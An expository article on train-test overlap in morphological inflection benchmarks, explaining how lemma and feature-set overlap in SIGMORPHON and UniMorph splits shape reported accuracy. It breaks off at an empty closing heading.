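# Train-test overlap in tests of compositional generalisation: novel words and novel feature combinations

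## The inflection task and how it has been scored

Train-test overlap occurs when training material recurs in the data used to test a machine-learning model. In the simplest case, a whole question appears in both sets, and the model can answer it from memory. Overlap is less obvious when questions have parts. "Give the past tense of *walk*" combines a word with a grammatical instruction, and the training data may include that word in other forms, or that instruction with other words, but never the two together. Whether the question counts as new depends on which parts one considers, so a score is hard to interpret until someone has checked which parts appeared in training. This problem affects every test of compositional generalisation, the ability to deal with new combinations of familiar parts. Researchers have studied it in most detail for morphological inflection, a small, well-defined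 task in computational linguistics.

### Lemmas, feature sets and triples

Inflection is a change in a word's form that marks its grammatical role. English has little inflection. According to figures cited in *The SIGMORPHON 2016 Shared Task* (Cotterell, Kirov and colleagues, 2016), a regular English verb has four spellings, a Russian imperfective verb has 30 forms, and a verb in Archi, a language of the Caucasus, has 1,725 by a conservative count.

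Dictionaries list one form of each word, the lemma, and mostly leave out the rest. All the inflected forms of a lemma make up its paradigm, which one can picture as a table with a cell for each form. A feature set, meaning a bundle of grammatical properties, names the cell. The paradigm of *walk* looks like this in the field's usual notation:

| Feature set | In words | Form |
|---|---|---|
| V;NFIN | verb, infinitive | walk |
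| V;PRS;3;SG | verb, present, third person singular | walks |
| V;V.PTCP;PRS | verb, present participle | walking |
| V;PST | verb, past | walked |
| V;V.PTCP;PST | verb, past participle | walked |

In the inflection task, a system must produce a word's inflected form from its lemma and a feature set. It trains on complete triples, such as (walk, V;PST, walked), and at test time receives only the lemma and feature set. A harder variant, reinflection, starts from another inflected form, so a system must get from *ran* to *running*. The task is useful for generating text in languages with complex morphology, and Kodner, Payne and colleagues (2023), in *Morphological Inflection*, add that cognitive scientists have long used models of it to choose between theories of how people represent and acquire word forms.

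An answer counts as correct only if it matches the reference form character for character, so *walkd* for *walked* scores zero, as would an unrelated word. A system's accuracy on a language is its share of exact matches. The main reported score is usually the unweighted mean over languages, so a language with two hundred training examples counts as much as one with a hundred thousand. Organisers often also report edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn the answer into the reference, which distinguishes near misses from answers that are far off.

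Exact match also allows only one right answer, and usually there is only one. But the 2020 competition's data for Evenki, a Siberian language, came from transcribed speech in several dialects, with little attempt to standardise the spelling, and the systems averaged 53.8% on it. Vylomova, White and colleagues (2020), who ran the competition and describe it in *SIGMORPHON 2020 Shared Task 0*, concede that some of the answers marked wrong may be possible forms.

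### UniMorph and the shared tasks

Most of the data comes from UniMorph (Universal Morphology), a collaborative database of inflection tables that uses one scheme of grammatical features for every language. The first release covered eight languages, with all the data taken from the English edition of Wiktionary. *UniMorph 4.0* (Batsuren, Goldman and colleagues, 2022) reports 182 languages and 122 million inflected forms for the fourth release. *CommonMorph* (Mahmudi, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) reports only 169 languages, which it puts at under 2.5% of the world's total. The amount of data per language varies widely. Manx has one lemma with 14 forms, while Czech has about 800,000 lemmas with 50.3 million forms.

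UniMorph is a database of word types. Each entry maps a lemma and a tag to a surface form, as *Marrying Universal Dependencies and Universal Morphology* (2018) explains, and the tables extracted from Wiktionary are complete paradigms, like those at the back of a grammar book. The past tense *walked* therefore appears once, however often people write it, alongside forms that hardly anyone has ever written.

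SIGMORPHON, the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) special interest group for computational morphology and phonology, used such tables to run shared tasks. In a shared task, the organisers give every team the same training data and rank the teams' answers on a common set of test items, whose correct answers are withheld. The 2016 round had 10 languages. Its best system averaged 95.56% accuracy at inflection from the lemma, with Maltese the hardest language (88.99%) and Hungarian the easiest (99.30%), and neural networks outperformed all other systems by a wide margin. The *CoNLL-SIGMORPHON 2017 Shared Task* (2017) covered 52 languages and had teams train on large, medium and small datasets.

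The 2020 task covered 90 languages and received 22 systems. Four of these, all neural, beat the organisers' best baseline, with average accuracies between 90.5% and 91.2%. The languages ranged from English to Murrinh-Patha, an Australian language whose verbs have 39 conjugation classes, and several had fewer than 400 training examples. The systems made errors on different items, so the average rises to 97.9% if an item counts as correct whenever at least one system, baselines included, got it right.

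Vylomova and colleagues asked whether inflection had become a solved problem "in certain scenarios". They found that most systems did very well on the Austronesian and Niger-Congo languages but much less consistently on the Uralic and Oto-Manguean ones, and they warned that the sources for Niger-Congo may have leaned towards regular forms. Others were less careful. In *(Un)solving Morphological Inflection*, Goldman, Guriel and Tsarfaty (2021) report, and dispute, a view of the task as "essentially already solved". Scores had levelled off near the top, researchers were moving towards versions of the task with little or no supervision, and the 2021 round drew two submissions, after ten teams had entered the year before.

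### Why a learner must go beyond its data

A system that solves the inflection task would at least have to produce forms it has never encountered, because no learner encounters most forms.

People use words very unevenly. In a Zipfian distribution, the usual description of word frequencies, the second most common item occurs about half as often as the first, the third about a third as often, and so on down a long tail of items that turn up once or twice in a million words. The forms within a paradigm are just as lopsided. Kodner (2023), in *Laissez-faire Analogical Change*, measures this with paradigm saturation, which for a given lemma in a given corpus is

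paradigm saturation = (forms of the lemma that occur in the corpus) ÷ (forms that its paradigm contains).

Kodner and colleagues report that in millions of words of Spanish speech addressed to children, the median verb appears in the equivalent of two of its three dozen possible forms. Counts that divide the paradigm more finely give similar results. Kodner's table has 67 cells for the Spanish verb, with a median saturation of 4.48%, or three forms. Payne, Kodner and Yang, in *Learning Morphological Productivity as Meaning-Form Mappings*, cite a mean saturation of 7.9% and note that even *decir* ("to say"), the best-attested verb, appears in only 46 of 55 categories.

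Spanish is no outlier. The first three columns below are from Kodner; the last multiplies the second by the third.

| Verbs in | Cells in the paradigm | Median saturation | Forms of the median verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, speech to children | 5 | 40.0% | 2 |
| German, speech to children | 29 | 6.90% | 2 |
| Spanish, speech to children | 67 | 4.48% | 3 |
| Latin, historical texts | 113 | 2.65% | 3 |
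| Turkish, modern texts | 120 | 1.67% | 2 |
| Finnish, modern texts | 150 | 1.33% | 2 |

The typical verb appears in two or three forms, whether the language has five or 150. In Latin samples of 100,000 to 500,000 words, Kodner found the distribution about as sparse and skewed in the largest sample as in the smallest, because a larger corpus adds new rare verbs as well as new forms of the old ones.

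A learner in this position has to generalise to new words and to new cells. Somebody who has heard a verb once, in the present tense, will sooner or later need its past tense, and has to work it out from the past tenses of other verbs. The Spanish second person plural of the imperfect subjunctive occurs with just two verbs in the child-directed data, so a child may well have to produce it without having heard it, using the forms in other cells as a guide. An important difference is that a language keeps acquiring new words, while its stock of cells is more or less fixed.

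Children manage both. Payne and colleagues cite a corpus of about 5,700 verb forms that young Spanish speakers produced. In all but two of the 168 errors, the child had applied a regular pattern to an irregular verb, the equivalent of English *goed*. A child who only repeated forms from memory would not make this kind of mistake.

### What "compositional" means here

An answer is compositional when it follows from known parts and known ways of combining them. The present tense of *hablar* ("to speak") is *hablo, hablas, habla, hablamos, habláis, hablan*. A learner who has worked out the endings from this verb and a few like it can produce *caminamos* ("we walk") the first time they see *caminar* ("to walk"), because they know the stem, the ending and how to join them.

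Whether a new cell tests composition depends on the language. Turkish is agglutinative, which means that each grammatical feature tends to have its own affix. "Cat" is *kedi*, "cats" is *kediler* and "at the cat" is *kedide*, and from these three forms one can work out that "at the cats" is *kedilerde*. Czech is fusional, which means that one ending expresses several features at once. In *kočkách*, the plural locative of "cat", the ending *-ách* marks case and number together, and one can't work it out from the singular locative *kočce* or the plain plural *kočky*. A learner that fails on a new combination of this kind has not necessarily failed at composition, because it has no known parts from which to build the form.

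Irregular words set the other limit. The second person singular future of *decir* is *dirás*, though the regular pattern would give *decirás*, and a learner cannot find the right answer by combining parts without having met that form or one very like it. Kodner points out that this limits how much irregularity a language can have. An irregular form survives only if learners hear it often enough to memorise it, and since they hear only a few forms, the rest must be largely predictable. Spanish children hear *decir* in more forms than any other verb, which helps explain why it can be irregular.

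So an inflection test mixes items that call for composition with items that call for memory, and a system could do well using either. To tell composition from memory, one has to know what the system saw in training.

### The rule that the splits followed

Machine learning researchers normally use a train-test split, fitting the model on one portion of the data and measuring it on another that was not used in training. For each language, the 2020 organisers took the nouns, verbs and adjectives, removed duplicate triples, and randomly assigned 70% of the rest to training, 10% to development (the portion on which teams tune their systems) and 20% to test. No triple in the training set may appear in the test set. Goldman and colleagues find that all the SIGMORPHON inflection tasks followed this rule except a paradigm-completion track in 2017.

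Under this split, a program that stores its training triples and looks up the answers finds none of the test answers and scores zero. Any system with a respectable score must therefore be doing more than lookup.

But the rule only prevents whole triples from appearing in both the training and test sets. Suppose the training set contains (walk, V;V.PTCP;PRS, walking) and (jump, V;PST, jumped), and the test set includes *walk* with V;PST. The test triple is new, but the model has already seen both the verb and the past tense. As Kodner and colleagues note, lemmas and feature sets combine independently, so either can reappear at test time without breaking the rule. A random split makes this very likely. If a noun has ten forms in the data and one lands in the test set, the chance that none of the other nine lands in training is about 0.3 to the ninth power, or roughly one in 50,000. Feature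 sets are even more likely to recur, because hundreds or thousands of lemmas can share them.

Goldman, Batsuren and colleagues (2023) write in *SIGMORPHON–UniMorph 2023 Shared Task 0* that the early rounds of the series aimed mainly at generalisation across languages. In the "Generalization Phase" of the 2020 round, teams received 45 languages they had not prepared for. Vylomova and colleagues published the share of test entries in each language whose lemma had occurred in training, but they ranked the systems on accuracy over the whole test set.

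The organisers also compared the task to the "wug" test of 1958, in which the psychologist Jean Berko asked children to inflect made-up words. The comparison is only partly right, because both *wug* and its plural were new to the children, whereas a random split of triples does not guarantee that the word itself is new. The first call for participation, ACL's *SIGMORPHON 2016 Shared Task*, described the problem as the analysis and generation of "previously unseen word forms". The test forms met that description, but the word, the feature set, both or neither might be familiar, and until 2021 the organisers left the mixture to chance.

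## Four kinds of test item

Two yes-or-no checks are enough to sort that mixture. Kodner, Khalifa and colleagues (2022), in *SIGMORPHON–UniMorph 2022 Shared Task 0*, applied them to every test item in that year's competition, which no earlier round had done. The procedure is short:

1. Collect all the lemmas in the training triples into a set *L*, and all the feature sets into a set *F*.
2. Discard every test item whose lemma and feature set occur together in a training triple.
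3. For each remaining item, check whether its lemma is in *L* and whether its feature set is in *F*.

If both checks succeed, the item is "both seen". If only one succeeds, only the lemma or only the feature set was seen. If both fail, neither was seen. Step 2 is needed because a question from the training data would otherwise pass both checks and be counted as "both seen".

In *Morphological Inflection*, Kodner and colleagues work through an example with just two training triples, (see, V;V.PTCP;PRS, seeing) and (sit, V;PST, sat). Here *L* contains *see* and *sit*, and *F* contains the present participle and the past tense. Four test items cover the four types:

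| Test item | Answer | Lemma in *L*? | Feature set in *F*? | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| see, V;PST | saw | yes | yes | both seen |
| sit, V;NFIN | sit | yes | no | only the lemma seen |
| eat, V;PST | ate | no | yes | only the feature set seen |
| run, V;PRS;3;SG | runs | no | no | neither seen |

The last column records what evidence the training data provide for each type, not how difficult the items are. *Runs* is perfectly regular, although it belongs to the type with the least evidence. *Saw* belongs to the type with the most evidence, but it cannot be predicted from *seeing* and *sat*.

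A test item's type also depends on the training set. Most languages in the 2022 task had a small training set of 700 triples, a large one of 7,000 that included the small one, and a single test set. With the small training set, 419 of the 2,000 Hebrew test items had both the lemma and the feature set seen, 454 had only the lemma seen, 581 had only the feature set seen, and 546 had neither seen. With the large one, 1,000 had both seen and 1,000 had only the lemma seen.

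### What each type requires

Sparse data create two problems for a learner, unseen lemmas and unseen feature sets, and the four types of item separate them. If only the feature set appeared in training, the model must apply it to a new lemma. If only the lemma appeared, the model must inflect it for a new feature set. If neither appeared, it faces both problems at once. If both appeared, it only has to combine them.

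Arranged in a grid, the types also give the larger groups that most results refer to:

| | Seen feature set | Novel feature set |
|---|---|---|
| **Seen lemma** | both seen | only the lemma seen |
| **Novel lemma** | only the feature set seen | neither seen |

Each row or column combines two types of item. The accuracy gap between the two rows of one column measures the effect of an unfamiliar word, and the gap between the two columns of one row measures the effect of an unfamiliar feature combination. In *(Un)solving Morphological Inflection*, Goldman and colleagues separated only the rows, so *see* in the past tense and *sit* in the infinitive would fall into one group. This mixes the columns together, although they mattered far more than the rows in the 2022 task.

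The names for the types vary between papers. Kodner, Khalifa and Payne (2023), in *Exploring Linguistic Probes for Morphological Generalization*, name what is missing from training, using OOV ("out of vocabulary") for novel, where the other papers name what is present:

| Type | Kodner and colleagues, 2022 task | Kodner and colleagues, *Morphological Inflection* | Kodner and colleagues, probes |
|---|---|---|---|
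| both seen | Both Overlap | both | noOOV |
| only the lemma seen | Lemma Overlap | lemmaOnly | fsOOV |
| only the feature set seen | Feature Overlap | featsOnly | lmOOV |
| neither seen | Neither Overlap | neither | bothOOV |

"Both" and "bothOOV" are opposites. "Lemma overlap" is easier to misread. In the 2022 task it covers only the items with just the lemma seen. In *(Un)solving Morphological Inflection* and in Payne and Kodner's (2025) *Lemmas Matter, But Not Like That*, it covers every test item whose lemma occurs in training, including the both-seen items. For Hebrew with the small training set, lemma overlap is 22.7% in the first sense and 43.7% in the second. "Feature overlap" changed its meaning in the same way. Comparing figures across these papers therefore requires checking which sense applies. From here on, both terms have the broader sense.

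### Three meanings of "a novel feature combination"

The phrase "novel feature combination" can describe three different situations, and the grid separates only one of them from the others. A Turkish noun from the 2022 task makes the difference clear. Suppose the training data include these forms of *guakamole* ("guacamole"), where ACC is the accusative case, DAT the dative and PSS3S "his, her or its":

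| Feature set | Form |
|---|---|
| N;ACC;PL | guakamoleleri |
| N;DAT;SG | guakamoleye |
| N;ACC;PL;PSS3S | guakamolelerini |
| N;DAT;PL;PSS3S | guakamolelerine |

A new pairing combines a lemma and a feature set that both appear in the training data, but not together. If the first row were missing but other nouns in the training data had an accusative plural, *guakamole* with N;ACC;PL would be a new pairing, and the procedure would classify it as "both seen".

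A new bundle is a feature set that occurs with no noun in training, although each of its features occurs in other bundles. N;DAT;PL is one, if we assume that no noun supplies it. The answer can be worked out from the table, just as *kedilerde* was from other forms of "cat": *-ler-* marks the plural, *-in-* the possessor, *-i* the accusative and *-e* the dative (*-ye* straight after the noun's own final vowel). This gives *guakamolelere*, which is the correct dative plural. The accusative singular is slightly harder, because the table doesn't show whether it is *guakamolei* or *guakamoleyi*. The second is correct, and a learner could infer this from how other nouns keep two vowels apart. As a rule of thumb for whether such an item is feasible, Kodner and colleagues suggest asking "could an undergraduate solve it?"

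A new feature is one that never occurs in training. If no training triple has the ablative case ("from the guacamole"), there is no way to infer its ending, *-den*, from the training data. Neither an undergraduate nor a model could solve this item without outside knowledge of Turkish.

The membership check compares whole feature sets, so it returns "no" both for N;DAT;PL, a new combination of features seen in training, and for an ablative, a feature absent from training. Both items count as "only the lemma seen", so a single accuracy figure for that type averages fair items with impossible ones. The *see* and *sit* example shows how easily this goes unnoticed. Its two novel feature sets are V;NFIN and V;PRS;3;SG, but NFIN, 3 and SG do not appear in the two training triples, so neither set is a new combination of known features.

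Checking whether every feature in a novel feature set occurs somewhere in training would separate new bundles of known features from sets that contain a new feature. In their probe study, Kodner and colleagues instead chose by hand what to withhold from training in each language. For the Spanish future, which adds an ending to the infinitive (*correr* "to run", *correrás* "you will run"), they included two of the six combinations of person and number in training and tested on the other four. For English, they removed the tag NFIN from training altogether. NFIN leaves the verb unchanged, so a system could still succeed if it returned the lemma by default, but all three systems added endings such as *-ing* and *-ed* instead.

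A model must have seen each feature to work out a new bundle, but with fusional endings that is not enough. When the probes withheld most of the Spanish preterite, the models had seen every feature involved but still had no way to work out the *-ste* of *cocinaste* ("you cooked"). The same problem occurs even in Swahili, which is agglutinative. The simple past has *-li-*, but the past perfective has *-me-* and no *-li-*, so a model that builds the past perfective by combining the markers for its features gets the wrong form.

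A model may also give the right form for a cell absent from its training data by reusing the form from a neighbouring cell, because in some languages one form serves in many cells (syncretism). English *walked*, for example, is both a past tense and a past participle. A correct answer on a novel feature set is therefore weaker evidence of composition in English than in Turkish, which has less syncretism.

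Kodner and colleagues point out on a conference poster that novel feature sets are likely in large paradigms and unlikely in small ones. A training set of any reasonable size will contain all five cells of the English verb unless someone deliberately excludes one. When a paradigm has a hundred or more cells, a small training sample can miss several by chance.

### Cases where the definition needs a decision

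The procedure requires judgment about what goes into *L* and *F* and when two entries count as the same. These decisions can change an item's type.

The first problem is the development set, also called validation data. Developers often use it for tuning and for deciding when to stop training, so the system has had some contact with it. The 2022 definition refers only to the training set. The organisers drew the development set in the same way as the test set, taking half its items from feature sets kept out of training, and gave teams the answers. A feature set could therefore count as novel at test time under the official definition even if it had appeared, with its forms, in the development data. In *Morphological Inflection*, Kodner and colleagues counted overlap against the training and development sets together, which was sensible because one of their four systems trained on both. Payne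 and Kodner draw the two sets from the same pool of lemmas, so that a novel test lemma appears in neither, and they call the development set "fine-tune" data to avoid confusion about its purpose. Their convention is safer, because an item's parts should count as seen if any step of fitting or tuning used that item.

Where there are no training triples, "seen" needs a different definition. In *The SIGMORPHON 2020 Shared Task on Unsupervised Morphological Paradigm Completion* (2020), systems learned from raw text, and a lemma counted as seen if it appeared in that text. This definition is much looser. A text that contains *walk* may also contain *walked*, so the system may have seen the answer, though without a label. The organisers remarked that sorting the items by which inflected forms had occurred might give cleaner results.

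The lemma check compares spellings, but different words can share a spelling. Hungarian *szél*, for example, means both "wind" (plural *szelek*) and "edge" (plural *szélek*). If the training data contain forms of only one of these words, the check still counts the other as a seen lemma. English *walk*, which is both a noun and a verb, is a milder case of the same problem.

The reverse error is worse because it leaks test answers into training. Malouf, Ackerman and Semenuks report in *Lexical databases for computational analyses* that the Navajo section of Wiktionary has separate entries for *ké* ("foot") and three of its possessed forms, *bikee'*, *hakee'* and *akee'*. In UniMorph these look like four lemmas with the same inflected forms. A lemma split, which puts each whole paradigm in either training or test, could put *ké* in training and *bikee'* in test. *Bikee'* would then count as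 a novel lemma even though the model had seen its inflected forms in training.

Some cells hold more than one form. The past tense of *dive* is *dived* or *dove*, and the definite singular of the Norwegian Nynorsk word for "trophy" has four spellings. In a 2019 copy of UniMorph, Malouf and colleagues found lemmas with several forms in one cell in 18 of the 55 languages with enough noun data and 19 of the 61 with enough verb data. In most of those languages, this affected more than a tenth of the lemmas. Most of the extra forms are real, but some are extraction errors. Korean is an extreme case. *K-UniMorph* (2023), a Korean dataset built on the same scheme, has an average of 5.634 forms for each combination of lemma and feature set.

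A rule that only keeps whole triples apart misses such duplicates. If (dive, V;PST, dived) goes to training and (dive, V;PST, dove) to the test set, no triple occurs twice, but the model has already seen this lemma and feature set, and it is marked wrong if it repeats the form it learned. Step 2 of the procedure therefore has to compare the lemma and feature set and ignore the form. In 2022 Kodner and colleagues went further and removed from the development and test sets any item that shared its lemma and feature set with another triple in the data, which left Evenki, for example, with 1,743 test items instead of the planned 2,000. Even that would miss a single entry that contains several variants, such as the Ancient Greek genitive of *kouros* ("youth"), which lists five separated by slashes. A model would have to reproduce the whole string to be marked correct.

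### When the annotation decides what is new

Annotators differ in how they record feature sets. UniMorph's feature bundles are unordered. *Character-aware Transformers Learn an Irregular Morphological Pattern Yet None Generalize Like Humans* (2026) explains that V;IND;PRS;1;SG and V;PRS;IND;SG;1 name the same cell. A program that compares them as strings will wrongly report a novel feature set, so the 2022 organisers first put all the features into a standard order.

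Reordering does not help when the tags are inconsistent. In the Swahili data, Kodner and colleagues found that both PFV and PRF stood for the perfect aspect, so a model trained on one and tested on the other encountered a new tag for a feature it had already seen. After they merged the two tags, their systems handled novel feature sets much better in Swahili than in Spanish or English, whereas earlier studies had found no advantage for agglutinative languages like Swahili. They think the cleaner tags may explain part of the difference, but they did not test this on other languages.

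The choice of tag can also turn a new feature into a new bundle of known features. UniMorph originally tagged the non-third-person present of English verbs NFIN, like the infinitive. The probe study replaced NFIN with PRS, which also occurs in the tags of *walks* and *walking*. A model trained without NFIN has no basis for predicting the form from the original tag, whereas PRS has appeared in its training data. With the new tag, two of the three systems produced *-ing* forms, a sensible generalisation but a wrong one, since the correct form is *walk*.

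The problem is larger for verbs that agree with more than one participant, where one form can mark both who acts and whom the action affects. The older scheme gave each participant a single opaque tag, such as AC3SM for a third person singular masculine object. Guriel, Goldman and Tsarfaty proposed an extended scheme in *Morphological Reinflection with Multiple Arguments* and tried it on Georgian. Batsuren and colleagues adopted a layered version for UniMorph 4.0, in which the same object is ACC(3,SG,MASC). Suppose the training data include feminine objects, plural objects and masculine subjects, but no verb with a masculine singular object. Under the old scheme, the test item contains a tag the model has never seen. Under the new one, the model has seen every component and might work out the form for the new combination. The verb, its form and its type in the grid are the same in both cases,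 but failure on the item is informative only under the new scheme.

Test items have to be sorted before their layered features are taken out of their brackets, because the layers carry information that the sorting needs. According to Goldman and colleagues, all the systems in the 2023 shared task flattened the layers, so that V;PRS;NOM(1,SG);ACC(2,PL) became V;PRS;NOM;1;SG;ACC;2;PL. The order of the flattened features still distinguishes "I" acting on "you all" from "you all" acting on "me", but a program that treated them as an unordered set would count one as seen if the other was in training. Evenki nouns cause a similar problem. They can take the case ending of the noun they depend on after their own, so in "to the girl with the dog" the word for "dog" has two case endings, and their order matters.

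If a model receives each feature bundle as one indivisible symbol, every new bundle is a new symbol to it, even when the individual features are familiar. A low score on new bundles may then come from the input format.

### What a yes-or-no answer leaves out

The parts of a lemma can also be familiar or new. Spanish verbs fall into three classes, with infinitives in *-ar*, *-er* and *-ir*. One of the probes kept every *-ar* and *-ir* verb out of training and then tested on them. Under the procedure, these verbs count as novel lemmas, just like a new *-er* verb, although the model has never seen their full conjugation pattern. In Japanese, Kanji characters rarely recur from one word to the next, so a novel lemma usually contains characters that the model has never processed, and copying them into the answer becomes a separate problem.

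A lemma also counts as seen whether training includes one of its forms or most of its paradigm. We can distinguish these cases by the number of training triples that contain the lemma and by its paradigm saturation, measured here on the training set instead of a corpus. One language can be higher than another on the first measure and lower on the second. For the 2023 task, Goldman and colleagues drew 10,000 training triples for each language, from 400 lemmas in Swahili and 2,400 in English, which gives 25 forms per lemma in Swahili and about four in English. But a Swahili verb in those data has more than 14,000 cells, so 25 forms are less than 0.2% of its paradigm, while four forms are most of an English verb's paradigm.

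Payne and Kodner suspect that these quantities matter. They used 7,000 training triples for each of 36 languages, and the median language had 1,015 lemmas, or about seven triples per lemma. Accuracy on seen lemmas was slightly lower in languages with more lemmas in training. This may be because each lemma appeared in fewer training triples, or because the test sets of those languages contained more novel feature sets. The experiment did not separate the two explanations.

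Feature sets vary just as much. In the *see* and *sit* example, the past tense counts as seen because of *sat*, but no learner could infer *-ed* from that form. Ten regular verbs would have been far more useful to a learner, yet the procedure would still have counted the past tense as seen. In *Morphological Inflection*, Kodner and colleagues drew five random splits per language, each with novel feature sets in close to half of the test items. With the larger training set, the best and worst of the five differed by 13.06 percentage points in overall accuracy on average, against 3.99 points for ordinary random splits. Because the proportion of novel feature sets was nearly constant, they suspect that accuracy depends on which feature sets are in the training set and which are in the test set.

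## Why one overall score misleads

An overall accuracy pools the four types of test item, so it depends on how many items of each type the test set contains as well as on how well the system handles them. If *s* is a type's share of the test set and *a* is the system's accuracy on that type, then

overall accuracy = s₁a₁ + s₂a₂ + s₃a₃ + s₄a₄,

which is an average weighted by the shares. In the 2022 shared task, a novel feature set hurt accuracy far more than a novel lemma did, so for most purposes two groups are enough:

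overall accuracy = s × (accuracy on seen feature sets) + (1 − s) × (accuracy on novel feature sets),

where *s* is now the feature overlap. Take a system that answers 90% of the items with seen feature sets correctly and 30% of the others. It scores 87% if the feature overlap is 95%, and 60% if the overlap is 50%. Somebody who knows only the overall score can't tell a strong system on a hard test set from a weak system on an easy one.

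### Why random test sets are easy

Random sampling pushes the feature overlap up. Suppose a feature set occurs in *n* triples, and the split sends a fraction *r* of all triples to training. Pick a test item with that feature set. The feature set is novel only if the other *n* − 1 triples all missed the training set too, and each of them does so with probability 1 − *r*. Therefore

probability that the feature set is seen ≈ 1 − (1 − r)^(n−1).

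The formula is approximate because the split fixes the size of the training set, so triples are not assigned to training or test independently. With 70% of the data in training, as in the 2020 shared task, a test triple whose feature set occurs only twice in the data has a 70% chance of having that feature set in training too. The chance is 91% if the feature set occurs three times and 99% if it occurs five times. The average Turkish feature set in UniMorph occurs about 650 times.

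Rare feature sets do little to correct the imbalance because they supply so few test items. If half of a language's feature sets occurred with 1,000 lemmas each and the other half with only two, the rare half would account for 0.2% of the triples. In that half, 30% of test items would have a novel feature set, or about six in 10,000 test items overall.

The overlap can fall when the training set is a tiny sample of a large database, since *r* is then close to zero. In that case the formula simplifies to 1 − e^(−m), where *m* is the average number of training triples per feature set. So one can estimate the feature overlap before drawing any data, by dividing the size of the training set by the number of feature sets. The random samples that Kodner and colleagues drew for *Morphological Inflection* allow a check. Their large training sets had 1,600 triples, except in Swahili, where there were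 800:

| Language | Feature sets in the database | Training triples per feature set | Estimated feature overlap | Observed feature overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 11 | 145 | 100% | 100% |
| German | 113 | 14 | 100% | 99.8% |
| Spanish | 175 | 9.1 | 100% | 100% |
| Swahili | 257 | 3.1 | 96% | 96.2% |
| Arabic | 567 | 2.8 | 94% | 96.6% |
| Turkish | 883 | 1.8 | 84% | 84.4% |

The estimate is within three points of the observed overlap for every language, even though it wrongly assumes that all feature sets are equally common. With 400 training triples, the observed overlap for Turkish drops to 43.5%. The overlap is already fixed before any system is trained.

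### The same systems on three kinds of test set

Kodner and colleagues measured how much the sampling method matters. They took UniMorph data for the six languages in the table and counted how often each form occurs in speech to children for English, German and Spanish, in an annotated text collection for Arabic, and in Wikipedia for Swahili and Turkish. They then sampled the data in three ways. Uniform sampling gives every triple the same chance of being picked, frequency-weighted sampling picks common forms more often, and overlap-aware sampling limits items with seen feature sets to half of the test set. Each test set had 1,000 items, and they repeated every draw five times with different random seeds.

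They trained four systems on each draw, once with a small training set (400 triples) and once with the large one. One was a character-level transformer, a neural network that processes the word letter by letter. Two were versions of a neural transducer, which converts one string of characters into another. The "greedy" version commits to the likeliest character at each step, while the "beam" version keeps four candidates open. The last was a non-neural baseline that extracts the changes between lemmas and forms and applies the commonest change for the feature set in question. That makes 720 evaluations. Averaged over languages, systems and seeds, the results were:

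| Training set | Sampling | Feature overlap | Accuracy, seen feature sets | Accuracy, novel feature sets | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | uniform | 80.3% | 70.5% | 33.6% | 66.2% |
| Small | frequency-weighted | 90.4% | 79.3% | 22.8% | 74.2% |
| Small | overlap-aware | 48.8% | 79.6% | 31.1% | 54.8% |
| Large | uniform | 96.2% | 80.0% | 55.6% | 79.2% |
| Large | frequency-weighted | 95.4% | 85.9% | 23.7% | 83.8% |
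| Large | overlap-aware | 49.9% | 86.2% | 35.5% | 60.8% |

The last two rows make the cleanest comparison, because both strategies drew only forms that occur in the text corpora. Accuracy on seen feature sets is practically the same, yet the overall scores are 23 points apart. The weighted averages are:

- frequency-weighted: 0.954 × 85.9 + 0.046 × 23.7 = 83.0
- overlap-aware: 0.499 × 86.2 + 0.501 × 35.5 = 60.8

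(The first sum falls slightly short of the published 83.8 because multiplying averages over languages is not the same as averaging the products.) Accuracy on novel feature sets is higher on the test set with the lower overall score, so it can't explain the drop. Keeping the overlap-aware accuracies and changing only the feature overlap to 95.4% gives an overall score of 83.9%, so the mix of seen and novel feature sets accounts for the whole difference.

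Performance on novel feature sets therefore has very little effect on the overall score for a frequency-weighted test set. If every system had got every item with a novel feature set wrong, the average score would have dropped by about one point.

The same arithmetic complicates learning curves. On the uniform Turkish samples, accuracy rose from 31.5% with the small training set to 57.3% with the large one. With more data, the systems did better on each kind of item, and more of the test items had a feature set seen in training. The second effect accounts for seven or eight of the 26 points, depending on which accuracies one holds fixed. Both effects are real benefits, but only the first is a sign that the systems generalise better.

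Overall scores can also mislead in comparisons between years. Kodner and colleagues reported that average performance in the 2022 shared task fell substantially from the year before. The organisers had changed the languages and added many more novel feature sets to the test data, so the fall is not evidence that systems had got worse.

### What the overall score tracks

In the 2023 experiment, Kodner and colleagues also asked which types of item the overall score reflects. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two measures put the results in exactly the same order, −1 if the order is reversed, and around 0 if the orders are unrelated. For each type, they correlated accuracy on that type with overall accuracy:

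| Accuracy on | Uniform and frequency-weighted test sets | Overlap-aware test sets |
|---|---|---|
| seen feature sets | 0.97 | 0.45 |
| novel feature sets | 0.16 | 0.93 |
| both seen | 0.89 | 0.49 |
| only the feature set seen | 0.73 | 0.21 |
| only the lemma seen | 0.24 | 0.89 |
| neither seen | −0.04 | 0.85 |

When nobody controls the overlap, the overall score closely tracks accuracy on seen feature sets and is almost unrelated to accuracy on novel ones. When the test set is balanced, the overall score mainly reflects accuracy on novel feature sets, because each component affects the ranking in proportion to both its share of the test set and how much its accuracy varies. With the large training set, average accuracy on the overlap-aware test sets ranged from 76% to 92% across the six languages for seen feature sets, and more widely, from 19% to 46%, for novel ones. Kodner and colleagues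 recommend reporting accuracy on each type separately, however the test set is sampled.

A quick check is possible even for old results that nobody broke down by type. Kodner, Khalifa and colleagues (2024), in *The Language or the Task Design*, treat feature overlap as a ceiling: a system with no ability to handle novel feature sets cannot score above it. For Turkish in an earlier shared task, the numbers were:

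| Training triples | Feature overlap | Best system's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 39.6% | 39.5% |
| 1,000 | 94.1% | 90.7% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 98.5% |

The last column follows the overlap almost exactly, a match Kodner and colleagues call very suspicious, though it also looks like an ordinary learning curve for a system that needs plenty of data. The match doesn't prove that the system succeeds only on feature sets it has seen, because a system that got some novel sets right and an equal number of seen ones wrong would get the same score. Only a breakdown by type could distinguish the two cases. Across many languages, though, few of the best scores exceeded the feature overlap, while many exceeded the lemma overlap.

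### Rankings and random seeds

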